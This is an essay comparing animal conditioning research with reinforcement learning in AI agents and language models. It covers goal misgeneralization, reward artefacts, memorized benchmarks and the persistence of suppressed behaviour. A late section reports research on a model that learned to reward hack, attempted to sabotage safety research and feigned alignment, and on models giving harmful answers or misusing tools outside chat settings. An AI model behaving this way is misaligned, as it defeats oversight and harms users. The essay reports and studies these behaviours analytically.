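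The strongest evidence against Skinner is how the pecking developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food most often followed this behaviour. Accidental reinforcement should have made it permanent. Instead, it stopped abruptly and the birds began to peck. One bird first pecked in its eighth session.

Staddon and Simmelhag also moved two of the birds to a schedule where food did depend on pecking a lighted key. The birds' pattern of behaviour between meals hardly changed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that in experiments like this, the requirement to peck may mainly determine where the bird pecks.

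A Pavlovian explanation fits most of this. The time since the last meal signals food, and pigeons peck at food, so they come to peck when food is due. The pigeon whose pecks cancelled its food responded to a visual signal in the same way. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explanation was incomplete because it does not explain why the birds pecked at the wall. Pigeons will also peck at a signal for relief from electric shock, and it is not clear that shock itself makes a pigeon peck.

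The varied rituals Skinner reported may have been interim activities, which are often more striking than the terminal response. That can't be true of the hopping bird, because it started hopping 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next meal. Skinner never changed his mind. In a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he is "quite sure" of his observation, which he had repeated many times as a lecture demonstration.

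In *The basis of superstitious behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas tested accidental reinforcement against two other explanations. Their pigeons mostly approached the hopper wall, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and swung their necks like pendulums, but did not peck. The claim in a letter in the APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum* that all pigeons in replications peck as food approaches is therefore too simple. Skinner reported the pendulum movement as one of his pigeons' rituals, but Timberlake and Lucas saw it as part of a common pattern. A movement that looks like one bird's superstition may be something that many pigeons do near a food hopper.

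Accidental reinforcement could still have shaped some details, such as Skinner's bird walking the second time instead of hopping. But we don't need it to explain why a pigeon becomes active in a particular way just before food. The timing suggests that the birds anticipated the food, but not that they connected it with anything they did.

### Animals that stopped doing what paid

Keller and Marian Breland used methods from Skinner's laboratory to train animals for fairs, museums and television commercials. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes routines that the animals learned and later stopped performing properly.

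Trainers taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", with food after every four or five coins. At first a pig would run eagerly from coin to bank and back. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it didn't earn enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began to drag capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor.

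In each case the animal was treating an object as its species treats food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and rinse their prey, and chickens pound seed pods to break them open. The Brelands called the change "instinctive drift".

The pigs had been rewarded for carrying and depositing the coin, and rooting only delayed the reward. On a simple reading of the law of effect, rooting should have died away. Staddon and Simmelhag compare these cases to their pigeons. The comparison is plausible because an object that regularly comes before food could trigger food-handling through Pavlovian conditioning. The Brelands' report consists of professional anecdotes without control groups, but the problem appeared in pig after pig, and they lost exhibits they wanted to sell because of it.

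The pigs may still have known what depositing a coin brings and rooted anyway. The drift shows only that whatever they knew did not control their behaviour at that moment.

### A coin at the end of every level

The pigeons' food arrived regardless of what they did. Even when a reward depends on the right behaviour, it can still strengthen the wrong one if the two always occur together.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning programs. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent in such levels and then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and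 ran to the end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every level. No learning rule that depends only on the agent's experience of those levels could have distinguished the behavior the designers wanted from the other one, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Which behavior the agent learned must have depended on which was easier for its network to learn.

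Researchers have since shown that separating the two features remedies the problem. In the 2021 experiments, some agents sometimes met a randomly placed coin during training, and they made the mistake less often the more varied their levels had been. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, which was enough for it to find coins anywhere.

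Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected 59.13 per cent of the coins when their positions were random. But a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. The trained agent picked up coins that lay on its way and ran past the others.

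These tests do not show whether the agent represented any outcome. It may have run to the right because it predicted reaching the wall, or because the sight of the level triggered running.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's language models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger.

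ChatGPT users could at that time choose a personality for the model. One of them, "Nerdy", used a hidden instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

That alone does not show that reward was responsible, because an instruction to be playful might make a model mention goblins without any training. OpenAI therefore examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

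OpenAI also tracked the habit during training. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. This is consistent with how such models learn, since the same parameters produce the answers in both conditions. But the absolute increases could still be very different. For example, mentions would double in both conditions if they rose from 100 to 200 in every 10,000 answers with the instruction and from 1 to 2 without it.

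The account gives good evidence that a reward for style correlated with an incidental feature, and that the resulting habit spread beyond the situation in which OpenAI had rewarded it. It does not establish which feature raised the grader's scores. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too, so the higher scores could have come from that playfulness or from the word itself. Scoring pairs of answers that differed only in the creature word would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also does not give the size of the advantage in each dataset.

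The role of recycled answers is also uncertain. Developers often train models to imitate selected examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and some of the examples come from earlier models. OpenAI describes a loop in which reward makes mentions of goblins more common, answers containing them enter the examples, and imitating those answers makes them more common still. Imitation doesn't depend on reward, so the habit could keep growing after the original reward ended.

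OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. It never released that model with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, as the loop would predict. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the cause, so the reward may also have acted on it directly. Nobody has reported separating the two effects by training one copy of the model with the recycled examples and another without them. OpenAI's remedy can't separate them either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples at the same time.

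OpenAI had to rely on an instruction for GPT-5.5 itself. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that in the instructions for Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI twice told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

Nothing in the account suggests that the models expected a reward for using the word "goblin". The policy-gradient rule would make the word more common whether or not they expected one. Whether language models ever write with a grader in mind is a separate question that needs other experiments.

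### Better mathematics from random scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with scores unrelated to the quality of their answers, and some of the models improved.

They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of a group of answers as its baseline, and used a different reward for each copy. They then tested the copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The original model solved 49.4 per cent of these.

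| What earned a score of 1 in training | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers might work because many of them come from mostly sound reasoning. Random scores are harder to explain, because if most of the rewarded answers were right, most of the penalized ones were too.

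The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, or made them worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the models had finished their initial training, rewarding anything other than the correct answer changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

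Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit the Qwen model already had. In 65 per cent of its answers, it wrote a computer program while reasoning and then wrote down what the program would output, without being able to run it. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time. The others were right 28.0 per cent of the time, according to the paper's introduction. A table in the paper gives 35.0 per cent, but only the first figure fits the overall score of 49.4 per cent. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent.

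To check that the code itself helped, the researchers made models begin every answer by saying they would solve the problem in Python, a programming language. Without any training, the Qwen mathematics model's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, while one Llama model's fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

Code explains only part of the effect. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500.

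### How a random score can favour a habit

When the baseline is a group average, random scores should not make any answer more or less likely on average. Shao and colleagues found an exception caused by clipping, a safety feature that limits how much a round of updates can change the probability of each piece of text.

Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. Once the probability of a piece has fallen by more than that, the software ignores penalties but still applies rewards, so random scores push the probability back up. Once it has risen by more than 20 per cent, the software ignores rewards but still applies penalties, so random scores push it back down. A piece that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections roughly balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that a piece that starts at 0.85 can never pass its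 upper limit, which would be 1.02, because a probability cannot exceed 1. It can receive only the upward correction, so text that was already very likely becomes more likely.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs still did well and others did badly, depending on the random choices made during training. In their February 2026 revision, they state that clipping is the mechanism, which they had previously offered as a hypothesis, and add in the abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

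*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, the 2025 paper found that the bias from clipping was too small to carry a signal and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. The 2025 paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

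### Had the model seen the answers?

Wu and colleagues proposed that the Qwen models' training data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. On a newer set of problems, it completed none exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

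They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained the Qwen model on them. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no benefit, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined its performance.

Part of the original improvement may have been recovered performance rather than learning. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much worse on MATH-500 when given the problems in its official chat format. Random rewards mostly brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that training should at least improve on what the original model achieves with a good prompt.

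The evidence that the Qwen model had memorized test problems is very strong, but memorization may not explain everything. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems required longer calculations than MATH-500, with answers to many decimal places, and the model's confidence in each step was lower. Wu and colleagues themselves think that clipping brought out the memorized answers, so they disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about what clipping amplified.

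More recent experiments suggest that random rewards can improve a model even when it hasn't memorized the problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints, or saved copies, of an OLMo model on synthetic arithmetic problems. One came from the end of the model's first, general stage of training, and the other from slightly later, after it had begun a stage with more selective material. The researchers trained both on the same stored answers with the same random scores, in 16 runs for each pairing of checkpoint and answers. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both received identical answers and scores, the difference in gains must come from the checkpoints themselves.

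With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, and its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent. That run's 66.5-point rise accounts for 4.2 points of the average across 16 runs, so the other 15 gained almost nothing on average. Mao and colleagues stress that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. That is true of each run, but choosing the best run by its test score uses such information.

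Mao and colleagues also replaced the text of the problems with random characters and words. With the instruction to solve a mathematics problem left in, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23 per cent. The large gain seems to have depended on something in the input that brought out mathematical behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of these gains as unsettled, because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping.

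### Telling the causes apart

Training several learners under the same conditions helps to identify chance pairing, because habits formed by chance should differ between learners. The GRPO runs without clipping come closest to this pattern, since which copies improved depended only on luck. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons do not fit the pattern, because they all ended up pecking.

When features are correlated, most learners should make the same mistake, and longer training only strengthens it. An experimenter can identify the cause by separating the features, as researchers did when they moved the coin. The goblins are probably another example, although it may have been chance that the model's early playful answers contained goblins and not some other creature.

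When training amplifies what was already likely, the result depends more on the learner than on the reward. The Qwen model wrote more code under nearly every reward, at least at first, while training could not get a Llama model that never wrote code to start. The Brelands' animals also differed by species, but their case is not quite the same, because clipping favours text that is already very probable in the situation, whereas the pigs rooted little at first and more over time.

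Amplification by clipping is barely reinforcement in the sense used here. The random scores have to vary for anything to change, but code became more common because it was already common, not because better scores followed it. This resembles Thorndike's law of exercise more than his law of effect.

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers train a comparison model with spurious rewards whenever they test a new reward. The comparison model is a control, like the yoked insect in Horridge's experiment. If it improves as much as the model trained with the new reward, the relation between answer and score cannot have caused the improvement.

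## Does punishment work on a learner that cannot anticipate it?

Punishment, like reinforcement, can work without foresight. Severed spinal cords can learn from shocks without any sign of representing the next one. But people also use the word "punishment" for threats. Someone who reads a warning on an electric fence keeps her hands off it, although the fence has never shocked her. No past punishment explains her caution, so she must be connecting touching the fence with a shock that has not happened.

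A cow that has touched an electric fence stays away from it. It may expect another shock, but it may also just be frightened of the fence, or have a weaker tendency to push against it. A threat that nobody has yet carried out can deter only a learner with foresight, but past punishment can suppress behavior without it, so experimenters have to find out what the punished animal has learned.

### Pressing that comes back

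By the 1930s Thorndike no longer thought that punishment was the opposite of reward. He thought it worked only indirectly, by making behaviour more variable. The psychologist William Estes suspected that the punishments in this research, often just the word "wrong", had been too mild. In experiments published in 1944, he gave rats electric shocks for pressing a lever that had earned them food. Estes (1967) recalls in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* that stronger shocks and longer periods of punishment suppressed pressing more, and that at first he thought punishment must be the opposite of reward after all.

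He changed his mind because punished rats went back to pressing the lever. In one experiment, rats trained for an hour and then spent 40 minutes with the lever but no food, during which some received a shock for every press. Over the next four days, all the rats had an hour a day with neither food nor shocks. The punished rats' pressing rose until it matched that of the unpunished rats. If the shocks had weakened the habit as a lack of food does, their pressing should have started lower and continued to decline. Another punished group came to press more than the unpunished rats, but it had trained for five hours, so that comparison is less informative.

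Estes concluded that the shocks had mainly frightened the rats. He and Skinner had recently found that a signal for an unavoidable shock makes a rat stop pressing for food while the signal lasts. If the lever and the box became such signals, a rat would press less without learning what pressing does.

If this explanation is right, shocks unrelated to pressing should also suppress it. They did, with a similar pattern of recovery. Fear should also fade if the rats sit safely in the box. After ten minutes of punishment, Estes took away the lever and put some of the rats back in the box for two one-hour periods. These rats had no chance to learn that pressing was now safe, but when the lever returned, they recovered much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box.

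A frightened rat may well anticipate a shock when it sees the lever. But if that is all it has learned, it has not associated pressing the lever with the shock.

Recovery depends on how severe the punishment is. According to Solomon (1964), who describes shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, animals merely notice the weakest, stop temporarily but recover completely after stronger ones, and recover only in part after the strongest. *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962) reports that punished rats still weren't pressing two weeks later, and that only one of four started again when made much hungrier. In *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, Rachlin (1966) found that pigeons eventually pecked at their old rate although the shocks continued, so an animal can recover without discovering that punishment has ended.

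### Working so that nothing happens

Avoidance is harder to explain without foresight. Suppose a light comes on in a rat's box, and ten seconds later the floor delivers a shock unless the rat has jumped over a barrier. A well-trained rat jumps every time, so it never receives a shock. The law of effect explains behaviour by what followed it, but the important result of jumping is the absence of a shock. A natural explanation is that the rat jumps because it expects a shock if it stays.

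In 1947, O. H. Mowrer proposed an explanation that did not require this expectation. In his two-factor theory, the rat first learns to fear the light through Pavlovian conditioning, because shocks have followed it. Jumping then ends both the light and the fear, and this relief reinforces jumping. Because the relief is a real event that immediately follows the jump, the rat does not have to represent the shock it has avoided.

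If this is right, the fear should fade when the light stops leading to shocks, and the rat should then stop jumping because it has no fear to relieve. But Richard Solomon and his colleagues reported in 1953 that dogs could keep jumping for hundreds of trials without another shock, while showing fewer and fewer signs of fear. In 1963 Leon Kamin and his colleagues measured rats' fear of a warning signal by presenting it while they pressed a lever for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row were less disturbed by the signal than rats that had avoided it 9 times, though they were better at avoiding the shock. In 1966 Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline gave rats shocks at irregular times with no warning signal. Pressing a lever only made the shocks less frequent for a while, yet most of the rats learned to press it.

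In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that the animal expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays, and that it prefers no shock. Every successful jump confirms the first expectation and leaves the second untested, so avoidance can continue indefinitely without fear. The theory also explains why animals often stop avoiding after an experimenter blocks the jump and no shock comes, but Mowrer's theory predicts this too, because an animal that has to stay with the signal can lose its fear of it.

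Avoidance can also persist without fear in a learner that has no expectations. Tiago Maia pointed out in 2010 that a learner will keep avoiding if it stores a value for each situation and, separately, a tendency to act. Suppose the light has a value of −1 and safety a value of 0. Jumping takes the rat from −1 to 0, and this improvement of 1 strengthens its tendency to jump. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the light then rises to −0.5, so the next two jumps bring improvements of 0.5 and 0.25. Eventually the light is no longer frightening and jumping brings no relief. The tendency to jump then stops growing, but nothing weakens it, so the rat keeps jumping.

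Long-lasting avoidance is no more evidence of foresight than long-lasting lever pressing is. A better test is to change the outcome, as de Wit and colleagues did when they disconnected one of their students' electrodes. Long practice did not make the students press the pedal that this made useless any more often, but a rat in front of a barrier may behave differently.

Psychologists have also used avoidance to explain punishment. A rat that fears the lever might feel relief when it turns away, so turning away would replace pressing. Estes found this implausible, because shocks that suppress pressing within minutes often fail to teach a rat to avoid them. He also noted that punishing an avoidance response may not suppress it, and may even increase it. That makes sense if the shock renews the fear that drives the response. An animal that had linked the response to the shock should respond less.

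### Carrying on despite punishment

Some animals and people keep doing things that get them punished. They may not mind the punishment much, may want the reward more, or may not know that their own behaviour causes the punishment. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that distinguishes between these explanations.

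Researchers trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. About once a minute, one lever then also began to produce a ten-second signal that ended in a shock, while the other produced a harmless signal. Pressing the safe lever earned just as much food, so a rat could avoid every shock without going hungry. After six daily sessions, the researchers sorted the rats by behaviour. Fifteen had largely abandoned the punished lever and 33 had not.

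The two groups had pressed equally often before the punishment began, so the 33 were no keener on food. They were also just as afraid, because they cut their pressing by a similar amount during the signal for shock. But between signals, they pressed both levers slightly less than before, as rats do when shocks come regardless of their actions. The researchers conclude that these rats had most likely failed to learn which lever caused the shocks. They allow that the rats might have known and been unable to hold back, but a general lack of restraint is unlikely, because the same rats readily cut back during the signal. The proportion of 33 in 48 probably depends on the procedure, since most presses on the punished lever brought no shock.

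The researchers turned the task into a computer game for people, who can report their beliefs. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 135 students clicked on two planets, and half of the clicks on each planet earned 100 points. After a while, one click in five on one planet also summoned a pirate ship, which attacked six seconds later and took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet could summon a harmless ship.

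By the end, 43 students strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 did not. The 92 disliked losing points as much as the others did and enjoyed winning them slightly less, so neither indifference to loss nor greed explains their behaviour. They knew which ship attacked but had not worked out which planet brought it. Students' beliefs about the cause of the attacks alone predicted their group with 85 per cent accuracy, while questionnaires about impulsiveness and anxiety did not help.

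This result is a problem for the idea that punishment automatically weakens whatever came before it. The pirate ship appeared only a second and a half after the click, and the 92 students had learned to dislike the ship. A learner that adjusts its tendencies after each bad result should have begun to avoid that planet, whatever it believed, but these students did not. Either people don't learn this way in this kind of task, or they do so too slowly for it to show up in a short game.

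Reported beliefs might still result from behaviour rather than cause it. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing people's beliefs directly. After three blocks of the same game, the researchers told players which planet brought the attacks and made them pass a test on it before a final block. Across three experiments with 404 players, 104 had already learned to avoid the planet. Of the other 300, 191 avoided it once they had been told. Attacks continued during the final block and could have contributed, but the attacks in the three earlier blocks had not led these players to avoid the planet.

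A few sentences changed the behaviour of those 191 people after repeated punishment had failed to. This resembles deterrence by threat, except that they had already experienced the punishment. The other 109 carried on, and as a group they still tended to blame the wrong planet, even though they had passed the test. People were more likely to persist when attacks were rare, even when the researchers made the rare attacks more severe to keep the average loss per click on the planet the same. A punishment that rarely follows the behaviour is hard to learn about from experience, and its rarity can also make a true warning less convincing.

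### What extinction leaves behind

An experimenter can also reduce a behaviour by extinction, which means withholding the reward until the animal stops. Bouton argues that the animal learns to inhibit the response in the place where the reward was withheld, rather than unlearning it. His main evidence is renewal, in which the response returns when the animal goes somewhere else.

In the simplest design, a rat learns in one box, undergoes extinction in another and then goes back to the first. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes boxes that differed in their floors, walls and smell. A control group stays in the same box. If the response returns only in the rats that changed boxes, the passage of time can't have caused the return.

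The behavior that returns after extinction can be specific. In one experiment in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, only the middle lever in a row produced food, so the rats pressed mostly that lever and the ones beside it. During extinction in a different box, their presses became more scattered. When the rats returned to the first box, they resumed pressing and the old pattern briefly reappeared, so they must have kept some record of it.

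Renewal also follows punishment. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* notes that animals otherwise learn different things from extinction and punishment, because a punished animal usually still receives the reward and also learns about an unpleasant event. The original learning survives both procedures, and whether the animal shows it depends on where the animal is.

Renewal does not require foresight. Suppose a learner's tendency to press a lever is the sum of a strength for the lever and a strength for the room, and training in room A has raised each to 0.5, for a total of 1. Room B is new and has a strength of 0, so the total there starts at 0.5. Extinction in room B lowers both strengths equally until the total is 0, which leaves the lever at 0.25 and room B at −0.25. Back in room A, the total is 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75, so most of the pressing returns. In a new third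 room, the total would be only 0.25.

The last figure fits a result in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, where rats' responses to a signal for sugar returned in the original box but not reliably in a new one. *SSCC TD* simulates renewal in a learner that stores values for signals and their surroundings. It also notes that adding up strengths cannot explain every case, and responses sometimes return in new places.

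### What a negative score teaches a model

A negative score changes a language model by the same policy-gradient rule as a positive one, with the sign reversed. Suppose a model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. It produces the first and receives a reward of −1, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. The preference for the first output falls by 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, and the preferences for the other two rise by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are about 44, 44 and 12 per cent.

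The penalty shows that the first output was bad but not which output would be better. Most of the lost probability therefore goes to whatever was already likely, so the second output gains 14 points and the third only 2. If the second output is wrong too, the model will probably soon produce it and receive another penalty, which raises the first output back to 64 per cent and the third to just 13. A single reward for the third output at the start would have raised it from 10 to 31 per cent, but the model produces that output only one time in ten.

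Over many penalties, the one acceptable output does become more likely. Whether this is a practical way to train a model depends on how likely good answers already are. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each copy wrote eight answers to each problem. One copy was trained only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. The researchers then measured how often the models solved a new problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right.

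| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The term "negative reinforcement" in Zhu and colleagues' title is confusing, because they punished wrong answers. Psychologists use the term for making a behaviour more likely by removing something unpleasant, as when a thumb twitch switched off a noise in Hefferline's experiment.

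Penalties alone worked about as well as the usual mixture of rewards and penalties. Training with only rewards for correct answers made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it lost some of the variety that helps when it has 256 attempts at a problem. Penalties moved probability from wrong answers to the remaining possibilities, and they stopped changing the model's answers to a problem once it no longer got that problem wrong. The differences on AIME are weak evidence, since the competition has only 30 problems and the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent amounts to two of them.

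Zhu and colleagues think that penalties refine what a model already knows rather than teach it new behaviour. Their results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, support this. When it reasoned at length before answering, that model solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems. Penalties brought its quick mode up to 94.0 per cent, while rewards alone did not improve it. But their first model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved on similar problems when its scores were random. Training a copy with random penalties would have shown how much of its gain came from penalizing wrong answers and how much from changing the model in any way.

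How much a model learns from punishment also depends on which wrong answers the training penalizes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned considerably more from near misses than from random errors.

None of this requires the model to anticipate a penalty or read its score, and nothing in it corresponds to the fear that Estes found in his rats. A threat in the model's instructions would work differently, because the model would have to read the threat and take it into account.

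### Well behaved in conversation only

A behaviour that a penalty suppresses in one setting may survive in others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They had trained a model on programming tasks in which it could get high scores by cheating. It learned to cheat and also began to do worse things that the training had never rewarded, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. The researchers then gave it a common kind of safety training that rewarded good answers in conversation. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses software tools to do work over many steps.

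This resembles renewal. The model acquired the behaviour in one setting, the researchers appeared to suppress it in a second, and it returned in tests that resembled the first. But a rat in a renewal experiment stops making the same response that later returns. Conversational training gives a model few opportunities to sabotage a program, so the safety training may never have penalized sabotage. If so, the behaviour persisted because the training never suppressed it.

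*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, which made the models give harmful answers to ordinary questions as well. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the harmful answers disappeared from the standard tests. But harmful answers came back when the researchers asked the same questions and told the model to write its answer in a code template, which resembled the original training.

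Even this match is imperfect, because both stages trained the model to imitate examples and did not use reward or punishment. A renewal experiment would also include a setting unlike either stage of training. If the harmful answers returned there too, leaving the conversational setting would be enough to bring them back. If they returned only with the template for code, the cue from the original training would have to be responsible. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes for poisonous fish dishes and harmless recipes for other food. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. This suggests that the cue matters, though the model saw both kinds of recipe together and no later training suppressed the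 harmful answers.

The additive example shows how such a split could arise without foresight, since much of what safety training changes could become tied to features of a conversation. But a model with foresight could produce the same split, so the split alone cannot show which explanation is right. Such a model might recognize that a conversation looks like safety training and expect a penalty for misbehaving there but not during a programming task. This is plausible, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims.

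Other evidence of unsafe behaviour with tools looks less like renewal. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in conversation, then matching requests with tools, such as one for transferring money. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it had refused in conversation led to unsafe tool use. The model with the lowest figure rarely used its tools for harmful requests, but when it did, the result was always unsafe. Nobody had first trained these models to misuse the tools, so there was no original learning to return. The wording also differed, because the requests with tools named the tool to use.

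A model may also refuse less because it loses track of the harmful request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models which handle both images and text refused fewer harmful requests when they used tools. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusals. Rats need no such reminder to stop pressing in the box where extinction took place. The result in models suggests that part of the problem is what the model attends to rather than where it was trained.

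Safety training can affect behaviour outside the setting in which it was given. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training reduced the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Gunther, Denniston and Miller reported a similar effect in rats in 1998, when they found that extinguishing fear in several places made it less likely to return in a new one, although later experiments have had mixed results. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), even training that consisted only of written refusals made three models less likely to use a tool for harmful requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. The researchers trained each model only once, and the same training did not work as cleanly on the other models they tried.

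## How far ahead do animals link an action to its outcome?

A rat that presses a lever usually gets its pellet within a second or two, so even if it expects the pellet, it is not looking far ahead. Some researchers claim that apes and birds of the crow family, which seem to prepare for the next morning, look much further ahead. Two lengths of time are easy to confuse. One is the longest delay between an action and its outcome at which an animal can still learn to link them. The other is how far into the future the animal represents an outcome when it acts.

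### Food that comes late

Thorndike predicted that a cat would almost never learn to turn a button if the door opened 500 seconds later. Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths measured how long the delay could be before hungry rats failed to learn in *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement* (1992). A lever press brought food after a fixed delay, while yoked rats received food that did not depend on their pressing. Rats learned to press at delays of up to 32 seconds, but at 64 seconds they pressed no more than the yoked rats.

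Lattal and Gleeson reported in 1990 that rats and pigeons could learn a new response when the reward came up to 30 seconds later, without any trainer guiding them towards it. But a lever moves and clicks when pressed, and this immediate feedback might help the animal link the press to the reward. In *Acquisition of a spatially defined operant with delayed reinforcement* (1993), Critchfield and Lattal therefore replaced the lever with a light beam near the ceiling at the back of the box. Their rats learned to break the beam for food that came 30 seconds later.

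Delay also makes it harder to learn which action worked. When only one of seven levers produced food, rats pressed mainly that lever if the food came within two seconds. With delays of 16 or 32 seconds, they spread their presses across all seven.

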